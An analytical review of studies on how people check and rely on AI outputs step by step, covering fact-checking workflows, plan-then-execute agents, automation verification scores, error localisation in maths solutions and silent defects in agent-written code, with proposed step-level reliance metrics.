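A questionnaire about trust in the AI as a whole would not have revealed any of this. He and colleagues gave participants such a questionnaire at the end, and the four groups' answers did not differ significantly by the study's threshold. This fits Lee and See's warning that general trust is a poor guide to how people treat particular parts of a system.

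These results are evidence against using the workflow to help people, but not against using step scores to find out where people need help. The labelling task in MSTworkflow+ illustrates the difference. The researchers added it so that people would read the excerpts more carefully and judge the sub-facts better, but final accuracy was 0.62 with labelling and 0.66 without it.

A designer couldn't tell from final accuracy alone what had gone wrong. The step scores point to two problems. People judged the sub-facts less well with labelling than without it, as He and colleagues report from lower AR-Intermediate scores, although they don't give the two averages. They suspect that the extra work overloaded people. People were also more easily swayed by wrong advice, with an RSR of 0.46 against 0.65 without labelling. These results are evidence against the possibility that labelling improved people's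 judgements on the sub-facts but they gave in to the AI anyway.

He and colleagues consider H3 supported because participants with a higher AR-Intermediate also relied more appropriately on the final advice. But only the workflow groups have step scores, so it is unknown how well members of the Control group, which gave the best final answers, judged the sub-facts.

### Scoring a plan and its execution separately

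The sub-facts in this experiment were largely independent, so a mistake on one didn't prevent a correct judgement on the next. In many other tasks, each step builds on the one before, which makes a final score even harder to interpret. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, covers both the fact-checking experiment and a study of such tasks.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by using software tools. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, another old model. It first wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each main step into a single action, such as buying euros or booking a flight. The actions were simulated, so no real money changed hands.

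The study had a 2 × 2 design with four groups of 60 to 64 people. One group could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, but had to accept whatever the agent then did. Another had to accept the plan as it was, but could check and correct each action. The third group could do both, and the fourth could do neither.

Everyone worked on the same six tasks. The agent's original plans were flawed for three and sound for the other three. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant it covered the whole task with all the necessary details. They also checked whether the execution gave the correct result.

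After each stage, participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted it to lead to a correct outcome. From these answers the researchers calculated two scores for calibrated trust, which means trust that matches the quality of what the agent produced:

- **Calibrated trust in the plan** is 1 if the person trusts a plan rated 5 or distrusts a plan rated below 5, and 0 otherwise.
- **Calibrated trust in the execution** is 1 if the person trusts a correct execution or distrusts a wrong one, and 0 otherwise.

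The averages were 0.50 for the plan and 0.64 for the execution, but they varied widely between tasks. The table gives the lowest and highest average among the four groups. The quality figures for edited plans come from the two groups that could edit them.

| Task | Flaw in the original plan | Original quality | Quality after editing | Calibrated trust in plan | Calibrated trust in execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
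| Currency exchange | Two transactions in one step | 2 | 2.3–2.4 | 0.11–0.27 | 0.44–0.51 |
| Credit card payment | No step to look up the full card number | 3 | 2.9 | 0.11–0.21 | 0.71–0.83 |
| TV repair | A final step that matched none of the agent's tools | 3 | 2.7–2.9 | 0.03–0.10 | 0.41–0.60 |
| Alarm | None | 5 | 4.3–4.8 | 0.80–0.97 | 0.86–0.94 |
| Flights | None | 5 | 4.6–4.8 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.89–0.96 |
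| Trip to Japan | None | 5 | 4.6–4.7 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.28–0.42 |

The execution scores leave out cases in which a participant's edits had made the plan worse.

Calibrated trust never rose above 0.27 on the flawed plans, but was much higher on the sound ones. The two groups that couldn't edit plans trusted about 87% of both kinds, so they scored high on sound plans and low on flawed ones without recognising which were which. An average of 0.50 is what someone would get by trusting all six original plans.

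He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people because they were well organised and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

People judged the executions somewhat better. About 52% of the executions were correct, so someone who trusted every one would have scored about 0.52, but the actual average was 0.64. In the currency task, among people who could neither edit the plan nor check the actions, only 11% distrusted the plan, but 48% distrusted the execution, which failed every time. Many seem to have noticed a problem in the agent's actions that they had missed in its plan.

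Based on that difference, He et al. propose showing users the action each step will produce while they are still editing the plan. A single trust score for the whole task would not have given a designer a reason to consider this remedy.

However, the three tasks with flawed plans (currency, credit card and repair) were also the three that people in a pilot study had rated riskiest. The main study therefore can't show whether people would judge a flawed plan equally badly when little was at stake.

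### Where human correction helped

Letting people edit the plan didn't solve the problem. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits improved the average quality of the currency plan but made the repair plan and all three sound plans worse. The harm was greatest in the alarm task, where the agent set the alarms correctly in 95% and 89% of cases for the two groups that did not edit the plan, but only 75% and 82% for the two groups that could.

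Whether correction helped depended on where the agent had gone wrong, as the share of correct executions shows:

| Task | No control | Could check actions | Could edit the plan | Could do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one main step. Because the agent carried out only one action per step, it bought the euros but never sold the dollars. People who could check its actions couldn't add the missing one, since the plan had no step for it. Fixing this required splitting the step while editing the plan, and few of the people who could edit the plan did so.

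For the trip to Japan, by contrast, the plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request and then booked hotels for it. Editing the plan didn't help, but checking the actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%.

The averages across all six tasks hide both effects and do not differ significantly. A designer who looked only at these averages might conclude that human control makes little difference, even though the currency task needed correction during planning and the trip to Japan needed it during execution.

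The final results in this table, broken down by task, can show which kind of control helps, but finding that out took four groups. The calibrated trust of people with no control already pointed to the stage where control would help. On the currency task, they scored 0.11 for the plan and 0.48 for the execution, so they had more trouble judging the plan. For the trip to Japan, they scored 0.81 for the plan and 0.37 for the execution, so they had more trouble judging the execution.

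Scoring the plan separately also prevents researchers from blaming the wrong stage. Only 1.8% of plans rated 1 or 2 led to a correct execution, compared with 59% of those rated 3 or 4 and about 67% of those rated 5. With a bad enough plan, someone can check every action carefully and still fail. When a sound plan failed, the agent chose the right actions but got a detail wrong in 48.9% of cases, failed to produce a valid action at some step in 48.5%, and chose the wrong action in only 2.6%. A person who is short of time would therefore do better to check the details of an action, such as the amount or the date, before checking whether it is the right kind of action.

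Step scores can also be misleading, as the credit card task shows. Among people with no control, calibrated trust was 0.21 for the plan and 0.78 for the execution, which suggests that they needed help with the plan. Yet the agent completed the payment correctly in 78% of their cases despite the missing step, compared with 66% in the group that could edit the plan but not check the actions.

The score for trust in the plan didn't match the question people answered. The researchers asked whether the plan would lead to a correct outcome, but compared the answer with a rating of the plan's quality. Someone who trusted the credit card plan was usually right about the outcome but still scored 0. Someone who trusted the plan for Japan scored 1, even though the fully automatic agent went on to fail 94% of the time. Comparing people's answers with how often each plan succeeds would fix this.

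## The case for scoring how people check the AI's work

People can get both intermediate decisions and final answers right without checking anything. In the fact-checking experiment, calling every sub-fact true could have earned a high AR-Intermediate. While the AI is right, people who accept all of its work do as well as people who examine it. The difference appears only when the AI makes a mistake, and by then it may be too late to help.

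On a third view, researchers should therefore score whether people check where a fault would be and, if there is one, find it. Scoring this could identify careless users before the AI fails and distinguish people who never looked from people who looked but noticed nothing.

### Logging what operators open

Psychologists who study automation were recording how people checked automated systems well before chatbots existed. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and named the cause, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor. Students could order the repair at once or first compare the diagnosis with tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading appeared only when the student clicked on it and disappeared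 after ten seconds, so the researchers knew which ones each student had opened.

They also worked out which readings someone would need for each diagnosis, and used these to calculate a score:

Automation verification score = relevant readings opened ÷ all relevant readings

A score of 0 means the student accepted the diagnosis without opening any of the relevant readings, and a score of 1 means the student opened all of them. The average was 0.6.

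The aid correctly diagnosed the first nine faults. It named the wrong cause for the last of the 14 faults, and 74% of the 23 students in the analysis ordered the wrong repair. Those who caught the mistake had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it. Final decisions on those nine faults could not have shown this difference, because accepting the diagnosis was right every time. But only six students caught the mistake, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

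During training, about half of the students had seen the aid fail to raise an alarm. The logs show that these students later checked the system more often between alarms than the others did (19 clicks a minute against 14), but didn't check the aid's diagnoses any more thoroughly. They treated two functions of the aid differently, which Lee and See called functional specificity. Here it appears in behaviour rather than in questionnaire answers.

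### Looking without seeing

About a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had opened all the readings they needed to tell it was wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied such cases in two larger experiments with an updated version of the simulation, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*.

A stricter score counts only the readings necessary to confirm or rule out a diagnosis. In the first experiment, students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not necessary, but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. The broader score would have made them look increasingly careless, although they had mostly learned to check efficiently.

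Even so, 18 of the 42 students who had an aid followed its first wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so most of the 18 could probably have found it on their own. Eleven of those 18 had opened all the necessary readings.

Students who caught the mistake opened about as many readings as those who missed it, but they slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while the others kept to their usual pace. This doesn't prove that slower reading prevents mistakes, since people may slow down because they have already noticed something odd. Both groups had spent about the same time on each reading while the aid was still right, so no one could have predicted from their pace at that stage who would miss the mistake.

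In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 88 students, 11 accepted the diagnosis. Six of these had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of those four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much lower. Only one student knew what the readings showed and followed the aid anyway. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave a shorter first report of the same experiment in *Misuse of automation* (2010).

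Manzey and colleagues call those four students' problem "looking-but-not-seeing". The explanation is plausible, because only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had similar gaps in memory. But the evidence comes from very few people, and someone who has just accepted a diagnosis may misremember a reading as consistent with it.

Students were more careful with the aid if they had already seen it fail. Of the 44 who met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, only 2 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the other 44. In the longer sessions, students with this early experience opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0%. The first group's trust in the aid slowly recovered as it gave more correct diagnoses, but they kept checking. A researcher who had only the trust ratings might have concluded that the early failure was losing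 its effect.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed earlier research and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent people from being biased towards an automated aid's advice. The second experiment's results are somewhat more hopeful. The researchers warned every student to check the diagnoses, and a single experience of failure reduced errors well below the level with a warning alone.

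### Naming the faulty step

Click logs are less useful when all the information is on the screen. Researchers can instead ask people to name the step where the AI's reasoning goes wrong, a task known as error localisation.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested this with worked solutions to school mathematics problems. They analysed the answers of 125 undergraduates. Each student judged ten solutions as right or wrong and named the faulty step in any they called wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four display formats. One was ordinary text. The other three added a summary of the problem, matching colours for each quantity and buttons for moving through the solution. Of these three, one showed the solution as separate blocks of text, one as lines of simplified computer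 code and one as a graph of connected boxes.

| Format | Detection (right or wrong) | Localisation (faulty step) | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text in separate steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Scoring localisation reduces the credit people get for lucky guesses. Suppose one step in a five-step solution is wrong. Someone who tosses a coin to judge the solution will detect the error half the time, but if they also have to guess which step is wrong, they will get both right only one time in ten. This matters in this experiment because nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% on detection.

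Scoring how people check the AI's work also identifies those who reject a solution for a bad reason. A student who misreads a correct second step and calls the solution wrong, without ever noticing the real error in the fourth step, would still be scored as successful on detection.

The graph's advantage over plain text was about 12 percentage points for detection and 19 for localisation, so measuring detection alone would have understated how much the graph helped. The number of lucky correct rejections is harder to estimate, because Zhou and colleagues don't make clear whether the localisation percentages include errors that students overlooked. If those errors are excluded, subtracting the localisation percentages from the detection percentages would be misleading.

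The paper reports the same result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for three tests of whether the four formats differed in detection, localisation and response time. Three different sets of measurements are very unlikely to produce identical results, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The separate comparisons between plain text and each interactive format are more informative. They support the improvements in detection and localisation (for the graph, p = 0.003 and p < 0.001), but none of the differences in response time was statistically significant.

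Localisation can't show whether people recognise good work, because a correct solution has no faulty step to name. It also suits some errors better than others, since a missing step, one of the nine error types, is harder to point to than a wrong one.

### Silent defects in code

The students in the display experiment knew they were looking for errors. People who use AI agents at work often have no reason to suspect an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming. Each person completed six short tasks with a coding agent that wrote code directly into their file.

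The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks and visibly failed a set of automatic checks in another two. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements. Participants could not move on until the code passed the checks, but the instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions. The researchers have results for 71 tasks with silent defects, and participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%).

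Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight:

- **Perceived oversight** is how well people think they have checked the agent's work. Participants rated their confidence in the result and their own thoroughness from 1 to 5.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what people do to check it, such as reading the code, running tests or questioning the agent.
- **Effective oversight** is whether they find and fix the defect.

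Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they oversaw the AI. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 for 34 (79%) of the 43 missed defects that had a confidence rating. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing the same person's work on different tasks. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. They gave the ratings afterwards, so finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough. Participants who generally gave high ratings did not check more than those who generally gave low ones.

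### Where the checking broke down

One task was to write a program that adds up members' charges and subtracts their refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example from the instructions or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues used such distinctions to trace how far participants got on each of the 71 tasks:

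| How far the checking got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required automatic checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested a particular requirement, but not one that exposed the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants did more than the required checks on 65 of the 71 tasks (92%) but fixed only 39% of the defects. In 29 of the 43 failures, they never tested a particular requirement. A researcher who recorded only whether people had checked would wrongly conclude that oversight was excellent.

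The cases in the table may also need different remedies. Someone who reruns the supplied example needs help choosing a better test, while someone who already has the wrong total on the screen needs help interpreting it, like the students who opened the right reading but did not take it in.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. In the second half of the study, participants recognised defects on 54% of tasks, up from 31%, and fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. The share of tasks with extra checks stayed at about 92%. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but recording only whether people had checked would not have shown it.

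Effective oversight also depends on the person's skill and on the defect. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 fixed a defect that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. A low score may therefore mean that someone was careless, lacked the knowledge to check the code, or was given a hard defect.

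### Time, gaze and pauses

If researchers could recognise good checking from a person's behaviour, they wouldn't need to plant defects. Dissanayake and colleagues looked for signs of good checking using smart glasses, a fitness watch and a record of every keystroke.

The clearest difference was in time on task. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the code and testing it again. More time also didn't mean more success across tasks, since the refund task had the highest success rate and the shortest average time.

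Eye movements did not reliably indicate whether people fixed the defect. Across all participants, people's gaze settled on fewer points per minute when they fixed the defect than when they missed it, but the pattern reversed among the 16 people who did both. Heart and breathing measurements showed no reliable difference between the two outcomes.

Pauses in typing were more informative. People paused for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect and 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading the code or thinking about what could go wrong. A measure that treated typing as a sign of engagement would have rated people as less engaged on the tasks where they fixed the defect.

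A visible failure may also make people check the next piece of work more carefully. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the group with the intervening task, so this is weak evidence that the effect of a failure fades quickly. In the life-support simulation, students who had seen the aid fail were still checking more thoroughly after 20 correct diagnoses.

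### Behavioural signs of over-reliance

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in mouse and keyboard activity. Their 77 participants used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, which ran on the now outdated GPT-4, to include plausible errors and defend them if challenged.

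They measured over-reliance from the finished work. For the summary and the trip, this was the share of the planted errors that remained in it. For the ranking, it was how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it. Software then cut the activity logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones, and the researchers looked for groups that went with high or low over-reliance. They found five patterns:

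| Behaviour | With high over-reliance | With low over-reliance | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Pasted long passages five or six times a minute without editing | Pasted one to three times a minute, sometimes editing the text | Trip |
| Starting | No clear pattern | Read the task closely before using the chatbot | Summary, trip |
| Consulting | Went back to the chatbot for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone | Ranking |
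| Editing | Scrolled quickly and pasted large blocks | Made small changes at precise points | Summary |
| Hesitating | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | No clear pattern | Ranking |

The participants who hesitated seem to have noticed that something was wrong, but they made the mistake of taking their doubts to the chatbot, which was the source of the error. One asked it, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another reported explaining a disagreement to it and added that "it convinced me". Some of the programmers similarly asked the coding agent to check its own work. A log would record such questions as checks, although they provide little independent evidence.

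A pause can also mean opposite things. In the coding study, people who went longer without typing were more likely to fix the defect. In the ranking task, a long pause followed by a question to the chatbot appeared only among people with high over-reliance, though just nine people showed this pattern. Because neither activity nor inactivity shows how carefully someone is checking, researchers need to know what the person was looking at and whether it could have revealed the fault.

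Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance. None of the five patterns appeared in all three tasks, so a warning sign in one kind of work may not apply to another. Each task also had a 15-minute limit, and some people may have pasted text quickly because they were short of time.

Another weakness of the method is that it gave every stretch of activity the over-reliance score for the whole task, so a careful minute in a poor piece of work counted as a minute of high over-reliance. The patterns describe people who ended up with more or fewer errors, but they don't show when anyone relied on the chatbot too much. They also depend on the final result, so this kind of process measure can't yet replace outcome measures.

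### How much checking is enough

More checking is not always better. One of the programmers told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks "felt low stakes" and did not seem to deserve more effort. Checking less could be sensible in a real job, since people use an agent partly to save themselves work.

People seem less likely to complete a check when it takes more work. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students did 97.6% of the necessary checks when a diagnosis required only two readings, but 91.1% when they also had to adjust the system and watch what happened. The students with the most automated aid skipped the most steps in these difficult checks, mainly the adjustments.

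Neither the verification score nor the stages in the coding study include a standard for when to stop. The payoff approach of Guo and colleagues suggests one. A check is worth making if:

chance of a fault × chance that the check leads to a fix × cost of the fault > cost of the check

Suppose one in ten pieces of an agent's work has a fault, and a check that costs $5 of someone's time leads to a fix for half of the faulty pieces. On average, 20 checks fix one fault, at a cost of $100. That is worthwhile for a billing program whose errors cost $1,000 each, but not for a script that someone will use once and delete. Rerunning an example that cannot expose the fault wastes time in either case.

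## Does accuracy on a step measure reliance on the AI?

AR-Intermediate, the step score in the fact-checking experiment, is a person's average accuracy on the sub-facts. It is calculated without the AI's answers to those sub-facts. Participants couldn't have been following the AI either, because they judged all three sub-facts of a claim before seeing its answers. He and colleagues describe these judgements as independent.

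If the researchers had reversed every answer the AI gave on the first claim's sub-facts, each participant's score on that claim would have stayed the same. Scores on later claims could have changed only indirectly, for instance if people who had seen the AI make absurd mistakes began to read more carefully. A measure of reliance on the AI's answers should depend on what those answers are. Schemmer and colleagues adopt a definition of reliance as "user's behavior that follows from the advice of the system", and at this point in the task participants had no advice to follow.

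Accuracy can measure appropriate reliance if people see the advice before they answer. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high, and scored appropriate reliance as the share of right answers. Participants saw the AI's verdict before answering, and with two possible answers, they could be right only by following right advice or overriding wrong advice. Accuracy on sub-facts would also measure appropriate reliance if people judged them with the AI's answers on the screen. In the fact-checking experiment, people saw those answers only after judging the sub-facts, so AR-Intermediate measures how well people judge sub-facts on their own.

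### Relying on the AI's material

In their defence, He and colleagues argue that people in the workflow rely on "sub-task information" that the AI also uses. The system decided how to split the claim and which excerpts to show, so someone who works through those parts and excerpts has accepted a good deal from the system before it gives any answer.

A person who lets an AI choose both the questions and the reading can go badly wrong without ever seeing its conclusions, but AR-Intermediate can't show that this happened. The researchers kept only claims that the AI split correctly, so nobody could rely too much on a bad split. The system found the excerpts with a standard search formula that ranks texts by how often they contain the search terms. A participant who already knew that the GATS is a treaty got the same credit as one who learned it from the excerpt.

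To measure reliance on the retrieved excerpts, researchers could give one group the usual excerpts, a second group none and a third group misleading ones. The differences in accuracy would show how much people's judgements depended on the excerpts. AR-Evidence comes a little closer to measuring this reliance than AR-Intermediate, because it concerns the excerpts themselves. However, it measures whether people recognise a useful excerpt, and they may recognise one without using it.

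### The four records a step-level measure needs

For each step, a measure of reliance on the AI's answer needs:

1. the person's first judgement
2. the AI's answer
3. the person's revised judgement, after seeing that answer
4. the truth

With these, RAIR and RSR carry over directly from claims to sub-facts:

- **Step-level RAIR** = sub-facts the person corrected after seeing the AI's right answer ÷ all sub-facts where the person was first wrong and the AI right
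- **Step-level RSR** = sub-facts where the person kept a right answer ÷ all sub-facts where the person was first right and the AI wrong

The AI in the fact-checking experiment misjudged four of the 30 sub-facts. Suppose three people, J, K and L, each judge 22 of the same 30 correctly at first, which gives them an AR-Intermediate of 0.73, the average in the real experiment. They then see the AI's answers and may revise their own. For simplicity, nobody answers "uncertain" or changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

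| First judgement | AI's answer | Sub-facts | J right after revising | K right after revising | L right after revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| wrong | right | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| right | wrong | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| wrong | wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

| Score | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-Intermediate | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Step-level RAIR | 6/7 = 0.86 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 1/7 = 0.14 |
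| Step-level RSR | 3/3 = 1 | 0/3 = 0 | 3/3 = 1 |

J uses the AI's answers well, K gives in to them and L ignores them. All three have the same AR-Intermediate, because they differ only in what they do after it has been calculated.

He and colleagues collected everything except the revised judgement on each sub-fact. Their last screen showed people in the workflow conditions their own answers on the sub-facts next to the AI's, so they could have collected it with only three more questions per claim. Without those questions, it is hard to tell why some people reached the wrong verdict. For example, one true claim was about the renaming of the Orient Express company as Belmond, and the AI wrongly called two of its three sub-facts false. Only 14.5% of people in MSTworkflow gave the right final verdict. We can see from the data who judged all three sub-facts correctly at first. But if one of those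 people then answered "false", they may have accepted one or both of the AI's mistakes, or simply deferred to its verdict.

Researchers would also have to decide when to reveal the AI's answers. If people see each answer right after judging a sub-fact, it may influence how they judge the next one. Revealing all three answers at the end keeps the initial judgements independent of them, but by then people may have forgotten why they made those judgements.

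Researchers should also make sure that participants have noticed the AI's answer. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which used the two-stage procedure, participants had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted before they could give their final answer. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants separate verdicts based on photos and on specifications, but didn't check that these participants had noticed them. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish people who ignored a verdict from people who never looked at it.

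### What other experiments record

Some experiments record how people treat the AI's steps but not what they thought beforehand. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) studied a type of AI that first labels named features as present or absent, then calculates its answer from those labels. In one study, people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, with features such as "time pressure". In the other, they told two species of sparrow apart, with features such as "striped chest". One group in each study could switch any of the six features on or off and see the AI's answer update.

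For the emails, people in those groups changed 22% of the features the AI got wrong and 9% of those it got right. For the birds, they changed 33% and 5%. This difference is evidence of selective reliance on steps, which AR-Intermediate cannot provide. People still left most of the AI's wrong features unchanged.

Leaving a feature unchanged is ambiguous, though, because the person may have seen the same thing as the AI, deferred to it, or not looked. About a third of each group never changed any features. Changes can be ambiguous too. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, found that experts' changes were split almost evenly between correcting errors and adjusting features. Lay people with an accurate model mostly made adjustments, apparently to learn how it worked. Asking people to confirm which settings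 they believe before they move on would separate corrections from experiments.

Participants in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) predicted whether a university would admit an applicant. Before seeing the AI's figures, they stated how many percentage points each attribute, such as the applicant's grade average (GPA), added to or took off the chance of admission. They could then argue about the AI's figures with a chatbot and change their own. Although the study collected these first opinions on each attribute, it calculates its reliance measures from the overall prediction alone.

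One of those measures, the weight of advice, would work just as well for a single attribute:

Weight of advice = (revised figure − first figure) ÷ (AI's figure − first figure)

Suppose someone first estimates the effect of an applicant's GPA at −5 points, the AI's figure is +13, and the person revises the estimate to +4. The person has moved 9 of the 18 points toward the AI's figure, so the weight of advice is 0.5. The AI in this study adjusted its figures in response to people's arguments, so a researcher would need to record which figure the person had seen.

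None of these experiments has all four records for each step:

| Experiment | First judgement | AI's answer shown | Revised judgement | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, workflow groups | Yes | Yes, afterwards | No | Yes |
| Bogani and colleagues, interactive groups | No | Yes | Yes, if the person changes a feature | Yes |
| *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* | Yes | Yes, afterwards | Yes | No |
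| Mishra and colleagues, groups shown separate verdicts | No | Yes | No | No |

### Right verdicts from wrong steps

Even a complete record for every step would not stand in for a score on the final answer, since the two can come apart by a wide margin. Take again the person who has an independent 0.8 chance of judging each sub-fact correctly. On a claim with exactly one false sub-fact, there are four possibilities:

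| Judgement on the false sub-fact | Judgements on the two true sub-facts | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | both right | 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.512 | right |
| right | at least one wrong | 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.288 | right |
| wrong | at least one wrong | 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072 | right |
| wrong | both right | 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128 | wrong |

The two middle rows cover right verdicts with at least one wrong step. Together they make up 0.36 ÷ 0.872, or about 41%, of this person's right verdicts. In most of these cases, the person finds the false sub-fact but also doubts a true one. In the rest, the person misses the error and rejects the claim for a bad reason.

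The same calculation for other levels of skill gives a stranger result:

| Accuracy on each sub-fact | Right verdicts, true claim | Right verdicts, one false sub-fact | Share of those right verdicts with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 86% |
| 0.73 | 0.389 | 0.856 | 55% |
| 0.8 | 0.512 | 0.872 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.919 | 21% |

On false claims of this kind, someone who tosses a coin for every sub-fact reaches the right verdict slightly more often than someone who gets 80% of the sub-facts right, because the coin-tosser rejects nearly every claim. A researcher who had only the verdicts on such claims would learn almost nothing about how well people judge the sub-facts, but would see it clearly from verdicts on true claims.

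Real participants don't fit this model closely. They saw the AI's verdict before giving their own, and some sub-facts were much easier than others. In MSTworkflow, 98.4% of people got the true claim about the trade treaty right, far above the 0.389 that the table gives for the average step accuracy. Mistakes may not be independent either, since a careless reader is likely to get several sub-facts wrong.

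### Which steps should count most

AR-Intermediate gives every sub-fact the same weight. An obvious alternative is to weight each one by how much it affects the verdict. For the person with a step accuracy of 0.8, the effects are:

- **Any sub-fact of a true claim:** judging it correctly raises the chance of a right verdict from 0 to 0.64.
- **The false sub-fact of a false claim:** judging it correctly raises the chance from 0.36 to 1.
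- **A true sub-fact of a false claim:** judging it correctly *lowers* the chance from 1 to 0.84.

The last effect is negative because wrongly doubting a true sub-fact makes the person reject a claim that should be rejected. A score with these weights would subtract points for correct judgements, so it would be a poor measure of how well people handle steps.

Researchers could set the negative weights to zero. On a false claim with one false sub-fact, the score would then record only whether the person found the error, much like the error localisation task with mathematics problems. That suits a moderator who only has to decide whether to remove a post, but not a newspaper that has to print a correction. For example, the claim about the Travelling Church was false because the emigrants did take slaves with them. A correction that also said they never crossed the Cumberland Gap would be right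 that the claim was false, but would spread a new error. The right weights therefore depend on how people will use the steps, and researchers should choose them before they see the results.

Weighting the steps is easier when the system calculates its answer from them. In the email and bird studies, the AI combined the six features using fixed weights, so a researcher can work out for each item whether correcting a feature would have changed the AI's answer. A person who corrects an error that affected the answer and leaves one that didn't has used their time well, but would get only half credit if both steps counted equally.

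### When the evidence or the split is bad

Two of the fact-checking claims each had a sub-fact that the excerpts couldn't settle, so the best first answer was "uncertain". But He and colleagues count the AI's answers to all the sub-facts of these claims as correct, which implies each sub-fact had a label of "true" or "false". If so, AR-Intermediate counts "uncertain" as a mistake and a lucky guess as correct.

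The verdicts on these two claims suggest that missing evidence affected people who worked step by step:

| Claim with one unsettled sub-fact | Truth | Right verdicts, Control | Right verdicts, MSTworkflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adrian Haynes, a Wampanoag chief who served in the navy | True | 79.6% | 50.0% |
| Stephanie Flanders, a former BBC economics editor | False | 87.0% | 83.9% |

A likely explanation is that people who had just failed to confirm a sub-fact leaned towards "false", which made them less accurate on the true claim but did little harm to their accuracy on the false one. This explanation is only plausible, because there was just one claim of each kind.

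It's also unclear what appropriate reliance would be on such a step. Schemmer and colleagues point out that people who can't detect an AI's errors should always follow it if it is more accurate than they are on average, and never if it is less accurate. Someone without useful excerpts is in roughly that position. The AI was right on 26 of the 30 sub-facts, so anyone who knew this would have been sensible to switch from "uncertain" to its answer. Step-level RAIR leaves out such switches because "uncertain" is not a wrong first answer in the usual sense, so researchers should count them separately.

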